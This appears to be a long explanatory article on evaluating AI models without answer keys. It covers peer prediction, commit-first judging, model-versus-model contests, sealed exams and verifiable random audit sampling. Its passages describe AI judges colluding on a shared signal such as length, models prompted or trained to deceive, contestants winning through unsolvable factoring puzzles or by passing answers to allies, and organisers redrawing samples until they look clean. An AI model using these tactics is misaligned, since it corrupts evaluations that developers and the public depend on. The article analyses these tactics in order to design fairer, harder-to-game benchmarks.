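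The theorem also assumes that each judge has only one private opinion to report, but real judges could coordinate on something else. Suppose 26% of the summaries are long, and both judges call a summary "bad" whenever it is long. Each report then predicts the other perfectly. Once the expert learns this habit, the judges average 0.83 per summary, compared with 0.02 for honest reports. Two models with similar training could do this without conspiring, because both could mistake length for poor quality. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging problem that needs further research.

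Researchers have only recently begun to use peer prediction with language models. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to peer review, and Qiu and colleagues used it to evaluate and train the models themselves, with about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In one test, they told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then compared how well different scores separated the two groups. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked with an expert model more than 100 times smaller than the models it scored.

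They also retrained a model with 8 billion parameters, which they had previously trained to deceive, to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. These results are encouraging for cases where models deceive without coordinating. But the deceptive models in the evaluation test were following a prompt, so the test doesn't show how well the scores would work against models that had learned to raise them together.

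*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a simpler method, peer ranking, in which every model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. This combines the models' rankings but has no payment rule to make honest ranking the best strategy.

### Contradictions

Anyone can detect contradictions between a judge's verdicts without an answer key. Suppose a judge picks answer A when A comes first but picks B when B comes first. If one answer is better, at least one of these verdicts is wrong. The same applies to a judge that picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

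Contradictions set a minimum error rate. If a judge reverses its choice on 10% of pairs when the order changes, at least 5% of its verdicts are wrong, but the contradictions don't show which ones.

A lack of contradictions is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes both tests because, like the doubling program, it is consistent. A tester needs an outside fact to detect the bias.

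Figures in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) show how much an order test can miss. GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order on 8.3% of pairs, but 24.2% of its verdicts disagreed with human preferences. Even if both verdicts disagreed with humans on every pair where the verdict changed, GPT-5 would still have given the same verdict in both orders and disagreed with humans on about 16% of pairs. The order test would therefore miss at least 65% of the disagreements. Some of them may be human mistakes, but the test can't show which.

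### Letting opponents object

A long proof can be very hard to verify even when an error in one particular step is easy to confirm. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) uses this difference in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method for comparing models on questions that people can no longer mark. The method counts an answer as correct if no opponent produces an objection that survives checking.

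Two models take part in each contest. The benchmarker writes the question and looks for faults in the reply, and the answerer tries to solve it. The contest goes as follows:

1. The benchmarker writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models look for faults in both. If a single objection stands, the question is out.
3. The answerer replies. If it can't, the benchmarker wins.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the reply, in which case the answerer wins, or makes a specific objection. It can point to an error or to a gap that prevents anyone from checking the answer.
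5. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise a human decides whether the objection is valid.

The human adjudicator doesn't have to judge the whole answer, only the disputed point. If the adjudicator can't decide, the contest doesn't count.

A statistical model then turns wins and losses into rankings. It is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their matches:

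P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)).

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the benchmarker's strength, and δ is how much harder the question is than that benchmarker's usual ones. If β equals α + δ, the answerer has a 50% chance of winning. The chance is 73% if β is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Nobody has to label each question's difficulty, because the model estimates it from the results.

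The value of α combines skill at writing questions with skill at finding errors. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the benchmarker missed a mistake, and the result alone doesn't show which. Marro and colleagues therefore don't score the two skills separately.

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the other models' questions, which gave 2,464 possible contests. Removing faulty questions left 1,897 contests, of which the answerer won 1,226 (64.6%). The models' rankings as answerers broadly matched their scores on three human-written mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a match is fairly easy to achieve when the group includes both very weak and very strong models, as this one did.

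The voting models upheld 566 of about 620 objections to answers, rejected 10 and passed only 44 to human adjudicators. When weaker models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the humans, the rankings hardly changed. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak party can supervise stronger ones in this way. But those 44 objections affected only about 2% of the contests, so replacing the humans couldn't have changed the rankings much.

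The benchmarkers' ability to find errors matters more. They accepted 1,201 answers without objecting, and these make up 98% of the answerers' wins. In those cases, "correct" means that one model checked the answer for mistakes and reported none.

Some of the accepted answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of accepted answers to the same question and judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) could not both be right. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from frontier models. Marro and colleagues suggest that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be true, but strong models that share a mistake would also give compatible answers, and GPT-5.4 might make the same mistake. A tester could plant errors in answers and measure how often the critics miss them.

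Critique-Resilient Benchmarking works best where a mistake has a short proof, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critic can show that a summary gives the wrong dose, but has no comparable proof that it emphasizes the wrong things. Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and left open whether it would work for creative writing, ethics or policy analysis.

### Solving the task before judging it

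A judge that reads an answer before working out its own may accept it because it looks plausible. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it would make many mistakes. After training, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

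Other models also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Zhou formed a panel of judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before making any comparison, and it accepts the candidate answer only if the two match. Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.012 under this method, compared with 0.719 when it could see the candidate answer and was simply told to work out the solution and reject anything doubtful.

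Zhou measured both rates on a subset of 128 questions, so 0.012 is only about one wrong answer. But a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, gave almost the same rates on all 1,319 test questions, 0.012 before a round of training and 0.010 after.

A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, which explains the improvement. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit is roughly 0.07. When the judge could read the candidate first, its false positive rate was 0.719, so it wasn't solving the problems independently.

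By the same argument, the method will fail when the judge's own solutions are mostly wrong. In a coding test, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each problem and measured how far the judges' approval exceeded the programs' true pass rate. Committing first reduced this excess from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the excess rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

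Larger judges can have this problem too. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, published in September 2026, Gozel tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge of short Python programs. Another model wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge. Gozel then ran hidden tests to find wrongly rewarded programs, which scored at least 0.8 but were incorrect.

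The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run were wrongly rewarded. Gozel ran each method twice per task.

| Task | Standard judging | Commit-first judging | Judge's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the second task, the judge's program wrongly accepted badly formed durations. Programs scored highly for matching it, so the search tended to reproduce its mistake. In one run, the final programs passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's program, 0.667. In the other, they recovered to 0.958.

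The perfect result on intervals may also have been partly luck. The judge committed to a correct answer, but in Gozel's separate probe it solved the same task in only one of three tries. When a judge commits to one answer for a whole run, every later verdict can depend on that attempt.

The experiment had only four tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the first round, so there was nothing to game. Gozel also discloses that she is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the result agrees with Zhou's argument and with the failure of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

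Few people seem to use the method so far. Of 24 relevant default settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks, Gozel found none that had the judge commit first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate already in view, the version that did badly in Zhou's test.

An operator could publish a salted hash of the judge's answer before the candidate arrives, to prove to outsiders that the judge committed first. But commit-first judging needs answers that can match, such as numbers or program outputs. It is harder to apply to summaries, because two good summaries of the same report may have hardly a sentence in common.

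### Fixing the evidence first

For open-ended work, a judge could commit to its evidence instead of an answer. Singh tested this idea, which he calls evidence locking. The judge first reads both answers and records their strengths and errors without choosing a winner. The software freezes and hashes this record. The judge then chooses a winner from the record alone, without access to the question or the answers.

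Locking made the judges worse. The table compares locking with a single-step method in which the judge also had to list its evidence but could still see both answers when it decided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged the same 1,500 pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Method | Agreement with human preferences | Verdict changed with answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence in one step | 76.0 | 9.4 |
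| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Locked evidence | 71.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 | Evidence in one step | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | Locked evidence | 70.0 | 15.9 |

Listing evidence did no harm by itself, since the one-step method scored about the same as ordinary judging. Singh suggests that the record leaves out details the judge would need for a good decision. The experiment can't confirm this, because locking also split the work into two steps and froze the notes. The experiment also measured agreement with human preferences, which are not always right.

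A commit-first judge commits to its own answer but can still compare it with the candidate answer, while Singh's judge had only its notes. An auditor who wants a tamper-proof record can hash the notes and keep them, but should let the judge see the original answers again when it decides.

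## Can contestants test one another?

Contestants can test one another without an outside answer key if a program can check the answers. Each contestant writes questions that it can answer itself and tries to answer its rivals' questions. This gives a steady supply of new questions, which get harder as stronger contestants join. But a contestant can win by asking a question that nobody could answer without secret information, or by passing answers to an ally. When no program can check the answers, the organiser has to trust a judge again.

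### The contest of 1535

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, to a contest of this kind. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of translated letters and conversations, gives the rules. Each man wrote thirty problems and left them, sealed, with a notary named Zambelli. Whoever solved more of the other's problems within 40 or 50 days would win. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, a contestant also owed his rival a dinner for every problem he failed to solve.

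The deposit worked as a commitment, with an honest notary in place of a hash function, so neither man could change his problems after learning something about the other's.

All thirty of Fior's problems were of one type, in which the cube of an unknown number plus a multiple of that number equals a given number. One asked for a number that makes five when added to its own cube. Anyone can confirm by multiplying that the answer is about 1.516, but hardly anyone knew a rule for finding it. MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia* explains that Fior had learned the rule from his teacher, Scipione del Ferro. Tartaglia worked it out just in time and solved all thirty problems in two hours. His own problems were all different kinds, and Fior solved none of them.

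The dates are uncertain. Katscher dates Tartaglia's discovery to 12 February 1535, eight days before the solutions were due. According to the History News Network excerpt, the two men deposited their problems on 22 February, in which case Tartaglia already knew the rule when the contest began.

Fior's list shows a weakness of letting contestants write the test. All thirty of his problems tested the same skill, so Tartaglia's perfect score was evidence of only that skill. By custom, contestants could set only problems they knew how to solve, but sealing the questions did not enforce this rule.

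### Puzzles that a program can check

Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, use a program to enforce the old custom. They introduced the system in February 2026, and a later revision covers 18 models. Two models play a duel of 14 rounds, taking turns as proposer and solver. Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a short Python function that takes a value and returns True or False. It also supplies a sample value for which the function should return True.
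2. A program runs the function on the sample. If the result isn't True, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise, the solver sees the function but not the sample, and has to find a value that makes the function return True.
4. The program runs the function on the solver's value. If the result is True, the round is a draw. If not, the proposer gets a point.

One puzzle by Claude Opus 4.8 was to find a number between 10^18 and 10^60 that, like 36, is both a perfect square and a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. GPT-5.4 answered 2,507,180,834,294,496,361. This passed even though it differed from the proposer's sample, because the function accepts any correct value.

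The full tournament had 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles. The opponent solved 55.6% of the puzzles, and another 28.2% had a faulty sample, so the proposer won only about 16% of the rounds. In one faulty puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the theory behind an equation that Fermat posed in 1657 but made a multiplication error in its sample. The exception was GPT-5.4, which won 60.4% of its rounds as proposer and solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it faced as solver.

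Henniger and Poesia turned the duels into chess-style ratings and compared them with scores on five existing benchmarks. The rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.84, and the whole tournament cost about $2,400. Three repetitions of the tournament gave nearly the same ranking.

The ratings depend heavily on how carefully a model checks its own work. GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it received, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. But two-thirds of GPT-5.5's own samples were wrong, and it finished 14th, while Opus 4.8 finished third. The automatic check can also be too strict. Opus 4.8 once lost a round because it put the intended solution inside formatting marks.

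### Problems that need a verifier

Most mathematics problems don't come with a function that recognises a right answer. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) had 19 models write 30 problems each. For each problem, a model wrote a version whose answer was a single mathematical expression, then made it harder. Every other model tried to solve the problem, and software compared their answers with that of the model that wrote it.

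An author can get its own problem wrong or word it ambiguously. So whenever a solver's answer differed from the author's, a verifier model used the problem and the competing answers to decide whether there was a single well-defined answer and, if so, which one was right. For example, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem that required counting the subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer was 199, which the verifier corrected to 98.

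The verifier excluded 11 problems. The other 559, with 18 attempts at each, gave 10,062 results. Xu and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to these, which is a form of item response theory:

P(solver succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)).

Here s is the solver's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. The curve has the same shape as the one in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, but the solver's opponent is the problem instead of another model. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results together. Xu and colleagues then convert them to chess-style ratings. GPT-5.4's solver rating was 2268 and GPT-5.2's was 2047. This gap means that GPT-5.4 has a 78% chance of solving a problem that GPT-5.2 has a 50% chance of solving.

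A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved only 62.9% of the time. The margin between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

Most models struggled to write hard problems. Of the valid problems, 39% were answered correctly by every solver and so did not distinguish between the solvers. The two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, wrote harder problems: 27.6% of theirs were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other 17 models. These two were also the strongest solvers, so the comparison shows that problems get harder when a stronger model joins, not whenever a new one does.

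GPT-5.4, the best-rated solver, was also the verifier. When answers conflicted, it often had to choose between its own earlier answer and a rival's. If it repeated a mistake, the mistake became the official answer and counted in its favour.

Xu and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the verification on 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and on problems that both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They disagreed about two answers. Each model was wrong about one, and a majority vote over that model's repeated attempts corrected the error.

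The agreement on answers suggests that GPT-5.4's individual quirks had little effect on them, though it can't reveal mistakes that both models share. The agreement on exclusions is weaker evidence. A rate of 97.5% leaves about ten disagreements, and GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 problems in the whole benchmark, so the two verifiers may have agreed mostly because both kept nearly everything.

### Questions that a panel judges

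*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to subjects such as history, law and language. One model, the questioner, writes ten questions for another, the answerer, and the two then swap roles. The questioner sees how the answerer did on earlier questions, so it can look for weak spots. With each question, it submits a reference answer and a procedure for verifying it.

Three models that don't compete (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2) act as judges. The question goes ahead only if all three accept it as valid and its reference answer as correct. A majority of the judges then marks the reply. The questioner loses a point for a rejected question and gains one if the answerer fails a valid one. The answerer gains a point for a correct reply. In the first eight rounds, a third success in the same subject earns only half a point and later ones earn 0.2, which discourages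 lists like Fior's.

Ten models played 3,600 rounds. The table shows four of them, with all figures as percentages.

| Model | Correct replies to valid questions | Own questions that the opponent failed | Own questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 20.0 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.6 | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 4.4 | 30.0 |

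DeepSeek V4 Flash answered as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but exposed far fewer failures in its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 answered most questions correctly, but the judges rejected almost a third of the questions it wrote. Some rejected questions came with reasoning that contradicted the final answer. In others, the questioner found a flaw while checking and corrected its reasoning but not the question.

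After a model failed a question in a subject, it failed 18.3% of later questions from other questioners in that subject, compared with 3.6% in subjects where it had no earlier failure. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of real weaknesses rather than isolated hard questions. Part of the gap may come from differences between subjects, because models fail far more often in mathematics than in the humanities, whoever asks.

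All these results depend on the panel of judges. Answerers failed valid questions in only about 10% of rounds, or roughly 360 times. If the judges had approved a wrong reference answer in 2% of rounds, up to a fifth of those failures could be correct replies marked wrong. The judges also read the questioner's answer before judging it, and in Zhou's experiments judges who did this accepted many wrong answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's decisions don't independently establish correctness, and they haven't yet had experts audit the questions.

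### Newer and harder questions

All three systems produce, without human authors, questions that did not exist when the developers trained the models. The questions can also get harder during a contest. In *The Token Games*, where proposers see the results of earlier rounds, opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round of a duel and 74% in the last.

A new puzzle can have an answer that is already published. GPT-5.5 built one from the data of the first Bitcoin block. Finding the solution would normally take billions of hashes, but Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized it. Proposers have a reason to avoid such puzzles, since an opponent may have been trained on the same sources.

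When judges decide which questions are allowed, their ability limits how difficult the questions can be. *LivingArena* instructs its three judges to reject a question when in doubt, and a single rejection excludes it. A sound question that any one judge can't follow will therefore probably never reach the answerer.

The latest system, *Environment Duels* (2026), replaces single questions with interactive environments. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write ten environments each. Every model then plays all 90, including its own, which shows whether it can solve what it built.

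### Puzzles that only their author can solve

A model can write a puzzle whose answer it already knows by multiplying two 300-digit primes and asking for the factors. In *The Token Games*, the model's sample solution would pass the check, every opponent would fail, and the model would score a point each time. If both models did this, every duel would end in a draw, and if only one did, the result would show which model had thought of the trick.

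*MathDuels* would reward the same problem even more. When nobody solves a problem, its estimated difficulty rises as far as the fitting procedure allows. This raises the author's rating, even though the problem doesn't distinguish between the solvers.

Some existing puzzles come close to being cryptographic challenges. GPT-5.4 wrote six lines of code that hid a factoring problem, and Grok 4.20 couldn't solve it. The intended factor was 2^127 − 1, a famous prime that a solver might have recognised. Choosing primes at random would prevent this. The strongest proposers also often used hashes and ciphers. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and about half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing.

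Henniger and Poesia asked every proposer to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 failed on 99 of the 431 puzzles with which it had defeated an opponent, so nearly a quarter of its wins as proposer came from puzzles that neither model could solve from the code alone. Henniger and Poesia attribute such cases to genuine difficulty. The valid samples prove that solutions exist, but they don't show whether better reasoning could find them.

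An organiser could count a puzzle only if its author can solve it again in a fresh session. This would exclude factoring problems with truly random primes. But language models tend to repeat their choices, so a second copy of the author might choose the same "random" numbers as the first and use them to recover the secret.

Another possible rule requires at least one other contestant to solve the puzzle. This can't work with only two contestants, because it would cancel every point a proposer wins. Tartaglia's thirty problems would have earned him no points, since Fior solved none of them. The rule can work with more contestants, but it discards honest problems that are too hard for everyone else.

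Models don't always use the trick when they can. In one test, Xu and colleagues let four strong author models run code, which makes it easy to generate large primes, and solvers made about as many errors as before. However, nobody had trained those author models to maximise their ratings, as a developer competing for a prize might.

### Allies

Two contestants can also help each other. In *The Token Games*, a proposer that recognises an ally could deliberately submit a faulty sample in each of its seven rounds, giving the ally seven points. It could save its hardest puzzles for everyone else.

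Giving all contestants the same questions, as *MathDuels* does, prevents this kind of favouritism, but allies can still share secrets. Suppose an author sets a factoring problem and privately sends its ally the factors. The ally succeeds and every rival fails, so both benefit, the ally as a solver and the author as an author. The ally's success also satisfies the rule that another contestant must solve the problem.

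Models from the same company might gain a similar advantage by accident, because shared training could make one another's puzzles familiar. Henniger and Poesia found no sign of this. After they adjusted for each model's strength, the odds of solving a puzzle were only 3% higher when the proposer came from the same company as the solver, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Chen and colleagues removed one company's models at a time from a larger *LivingArena* tournament with 18 models, the ranking of the others hardly changed.

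These tests help detect accidental favouritism, but neither involved models set up to collude. An organiser can ignore results between entries with the same owner, but may not know that two separate owners have agreed to collude.

### Committing to the solution

Fior and Tartaglia committed only to their questions, but in 1539 the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano committed to his solutions as well. According to a letter in the MacTutor collection, he sent Tartaglia two questions by a messenger who carried the solutions separately and would hand them over if Tartaglia couldn't solve the questions. Cardano asked Tartaglia to return his own solutions first, so that Tartaglia couldn't read the answers and then claim to have known them.

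Salted hashes can replace the messenger. The author publishes its question with a hash of the solution, the solvers publish hashes of their replies, and everyone reveals their answers and salts after the deadline. The author then can't change its official answer after seeing the replies, or pose a question without having a solution and later present a rival's reply as its own. If a program can check the revealed solution, an author without a valid one loses the round.

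In *The Token Games*, the organiser already receives the sample before the solver sees the puzzle, so a commitment would help mainly when contestants don't trust the organiser to keep the sample secret. Hashing the sample would also stop the organiser from rejecting faulty puzzles at once, as it does now, so solvers would waste time on them until the deadline. That would have affected more than a quarter of the puzzles in the tournament.

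A commitment wouldn't stop the factoring trick, because the author has a real solution and can reveal it on time. It wouldn't stop collusion either, since the author can send the solution to an ally before publishing the hash. It also wouldn't replace the judge where no program checks the answer. If Kimi K2.5 had committed to its answer of 199, someone would still have had to work out that the right answer was 98.

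## How can a benchmark prove that its questions were fixed in advance and fairly drawn?

An organiser can publish salted hashes of its questions before testing starts, then use a later public random value to select which questions outsiders can inspect. The hashes prove that the organiser didn't change the questions afterwards, and the random selection prevents it from showing only the best ones. These steps don't prove that the questions are good, that the organiser included all of them, or that no developer had seen them.

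### Public questions leak and secret ones require trust

Published questions tend to end up in training data. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems.

Keeping the questions secret delays this, but outsiders then have to trust the organiser, because they can't tell whether questions are faulty or whether the organiser replaced some after seeing the results. For example, outsiders had little chance of discovering the errors in FrontierMath because nearly all of it is private. Showing a few examples doesn't help much, because the organiser has an incentive to choose good ones.

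### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose keeping the questions secret only until the test is over, as the international olympiads for school students do. Their event would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including time limits and output formats, but not the questions or even the types of task.
2. A committee selects tasks from public proposals. People who propose tasks normally can't enter models.
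3. The committee puts the questions and scoring code in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
4. Developers submit a final version of each model before they see any task.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same testing program.
6. They publish the scores, followed by the questions, the scoring code and the testing program.

Anyone can then check that the released archive matches the hash. The organisers should also publish a hash of the decryption key in step 3, because with some common encryption methods a dishonest organiser can build one archive that opens to different contents under different keys.

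Freezing the entries makes it harder to report scores selectively. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. The study found that one developer had tested as many as 27 private versions before releasing one. In the proposed exam, developers could still compare versions privately, but not on the exam questions.

Nobody has run an LLM Olympiad yet. Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. They say a good result would be stronger evidence of ability than an ordinary leaderboard score, but would not prove that the model had never seen the material.

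Some competitions in 2026 already used parts of the design. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) describes a contest on unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. It received 731 submissions from 46 teams, who had 30 minutes of computing time on one graphics processor. IOAI (2026), which runs an olympiad in artificial intelligence, set similar rules for its August track for AI models. Entrants receive three problems at the start of each student round, and one fixed environment scores every solution. But each organisation runs its own model and can submit up to 50 times per problem, so the track is less strict than one that allows only a single frozen entry.

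### A question bank that keeps changing

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PeerBench, which would test models continuously rather than occasionally, as an olympiad does. Contributors write private tests with their own scoring programs and commit to both. PeerBench runs each test once on every registered model, and at least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2 before it joins a live pool. As new tests arrive, PeerBench retires old or worthless ones and publishes them with the models' answers, the reviews and the scoring logs. Retired tests never count towards later scores.

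Better tests count for more. If q is a test's average rating and ρ is its contributor's reputation, the weight is

0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100),

with negative results set to zero. For a contributor with a reputation of 100, a test rated 1.5 has a weight of 1.35 and a test rated 0.5 has a weight of 0.65, so the first counts about twice as much.

A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus. Reviewers can see a test's existing ratings, so they can easily build a good reputation by copying them. A reviewer who alone notices a flaw loses reputation by reporting it, much as a judge loses by dissenting in another system that pays for agreement. Participants also put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct, but this deters only detectable misconduct.

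In the full design, models run in a sealed environment, and the system logs and signs every input and output. Wohnig and colleagues have put a prototype online, but it sends questions to the developers' servers, where the developers can record them. It also relies on a central server to schedule tests and update reputations.

Wohnig and colleagues recognise a conflict between speed and fairness. The fairest method would be to write the tests before a model's release, keep them secret, test all models on them at once and never use them again. This would use up questions quickly and make it harder to compare models from different rounds. The prototype instead scores new models on request, using whatever tests are in the pool. A company's latest model could therefore have trained on questions that its previous model received. Its score becomes fairer only as those questions are retired.

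PeerBench also relies on random checks, in which reviewers inspect a small part of the live tests and compare it with the commitments. The paper only sketches how to draw that part. Two PeerBench researchers later worked on NoCherry, a full protocol for this that gets its random numbers from a beacon.

### Random numbers that no one controls

NIST, the US standards agency, gives a general procedure for using a randomness beacon. The organiser first publishes a statement S that explains exactly how it will use the beacon's value from a particular future time. When the beacon publishes that value, R, the organiser hashes S and R together and uses the result to make its random choices, which anyone can check by repeating the calculation.

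If one organisation runs the beacon, it could know the values in advance. The beacon software drand avoids this by splitting a secret signing key among many computers, called nodes. In each round, the nodes sign a message with their shares of the key. Once enough nodes have signed, anyone can combine the partial signatures into one full signature, and its hash is the random value. According to Cloudflare's drand documentation, fewer nodes than the required number can neither predict nor bias this signature. The signature is also the same whichever nodes take part, so they can't try several combinations and choose the result they prefer.

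NoCherry uses drand's quicknet network, which a group of organisations called the League of Entropy launched in August 2023. The network publishes a value every three seconds. According to drand (2023), 12 of its 22 nodes had to cooperate to produce each value in October 2023. Twelve colluding nodes could therefore have computed every future value, but not changed any. A benchmark organiser that received those values early could have kept adjusting its commitment until the sample excluded the bad questions.

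### How NoCherry draws a sample

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe NoCherry in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Suppose an organiser has 1,000 secret questions and agrees to reveal a random 10% of them. The protocol works as follows:

1. The organiser hashes each question. It then hashes the result again with a fresh 32-byte salt.
2. It lists the 1,000 salted hashes in one document, along with the 10% rate, the name of the audit and the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor round. It signs the document.
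3. It sends the document to several servers that independent operators run. Each server records the arrival time and rejects the document if it arrives too late. The servers never see the questions.
4. Two rounds after the anchor round, the beacon publishes the value that selects the sample. Each server hashes this value with the commitment to work out which 100 questions the organiser must reveal.
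5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
6. The organiser reveals the selected questions and their salts. Anyone can check the signatures, recompute the selection and confirm that each question matches its salted hash. A missing question counts as a failure.

The checks in step 6 run offline, so they still work if the servers shut down. The documents are also small, at about 67 bytes per question.

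The anchor round makes all the servers use the same random value. Without it, each server would use the next beacon value after the document arrived, so small delays could give them different samples. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three local servers and the live beacon. Without an anchor, the servers used different rounds in 30 of 60 trials when arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds. With an anchor, all 807 submissions that the servers accepted used the correct round.

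If the anchor round appears at 12:00:00, servers accept the document until 12:00:05, and the selecting value appears at 12:00:06. An organiser that signs at 12:00:02 therefore has only three seconds to reach every server. Servers must reject late documents because an organiser that already knew the value could design its list around it.

A dishonest server could accept a late document and record a false arrival time. People who will rely on the audit therefore choose a set of servers in advance and require a receipt from each one. The organiser can then backdate a document only if all of those servers cooperate.

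### How many bad questions a sample finds

If each question has probability p of selection and k questions are bad, the sample misses all the bad ones with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it includes at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table gives this chance as a percentage.

| Share revealed | 1 bad question | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 39 |
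| 5% | 5 | 23 | 40 | 92 |
| 10% | 10 | 41 | 65 | 99.5 |

A 10% sample will almost certainly include at least one of fifty bad questions, but it will miss a single bad question nine times out of ten. The formula treats each question as a separate draw, whereas NoCherry draws exactly 100 questions in the example above. This difference matters little unless a large share of the questions are bad.

Random sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread faults. If specialists had checked a random 35 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, their sample would have included about 15 of the 147 with errors.

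If reviewers see a fixed percentage of the questions, the benchmark's size hardly affects their chance of drawing a bad one, but if they see a fixed number, an organiser can greatly reduce that chance by adding good questions. Suppose reviewers have time for only 100 questions, and ten of the benchmark's 1,000 questions are bad. Adding 9,000 sound but trivial questions would cut the sample from 10% to 1%, and the chance of drawing at least one bad question from 65% to about 10%.

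Every audit also uses up secret questions. If an organiser reveals a new random 10% of the full set each year, with repeats allowed between years, about half of the questions will be public after seven years. An organiser can reveal fewer questions at a time, but each audit will find fewer faults.

### Drawing again until the sample looks good

An organiser can cheat without breaking the cryptography by registering the same questions several times with different salts or in a different order. Each registration produces a different commitment and a new random sample. The organiser can then publish only the receipts for the most flattering sample.

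If a single sample exposes the organiser with probability P, then g independent samples all do so with probability P^g. The organiser needs only one clean sample, so it escapes with probability

1 − P^g.

If ten of 1,000 questions are bad, a random 10% sample has a 0.35 probability of containing none of them. An organiser who makes five hidden attempts has a 0.88 probability of getting at least one such sample, and twenty attempts make it almost certain. With fifty bad questions, about 150 attempts give the organiser an even chance. Each attempt takes a computer a fraction of a second.

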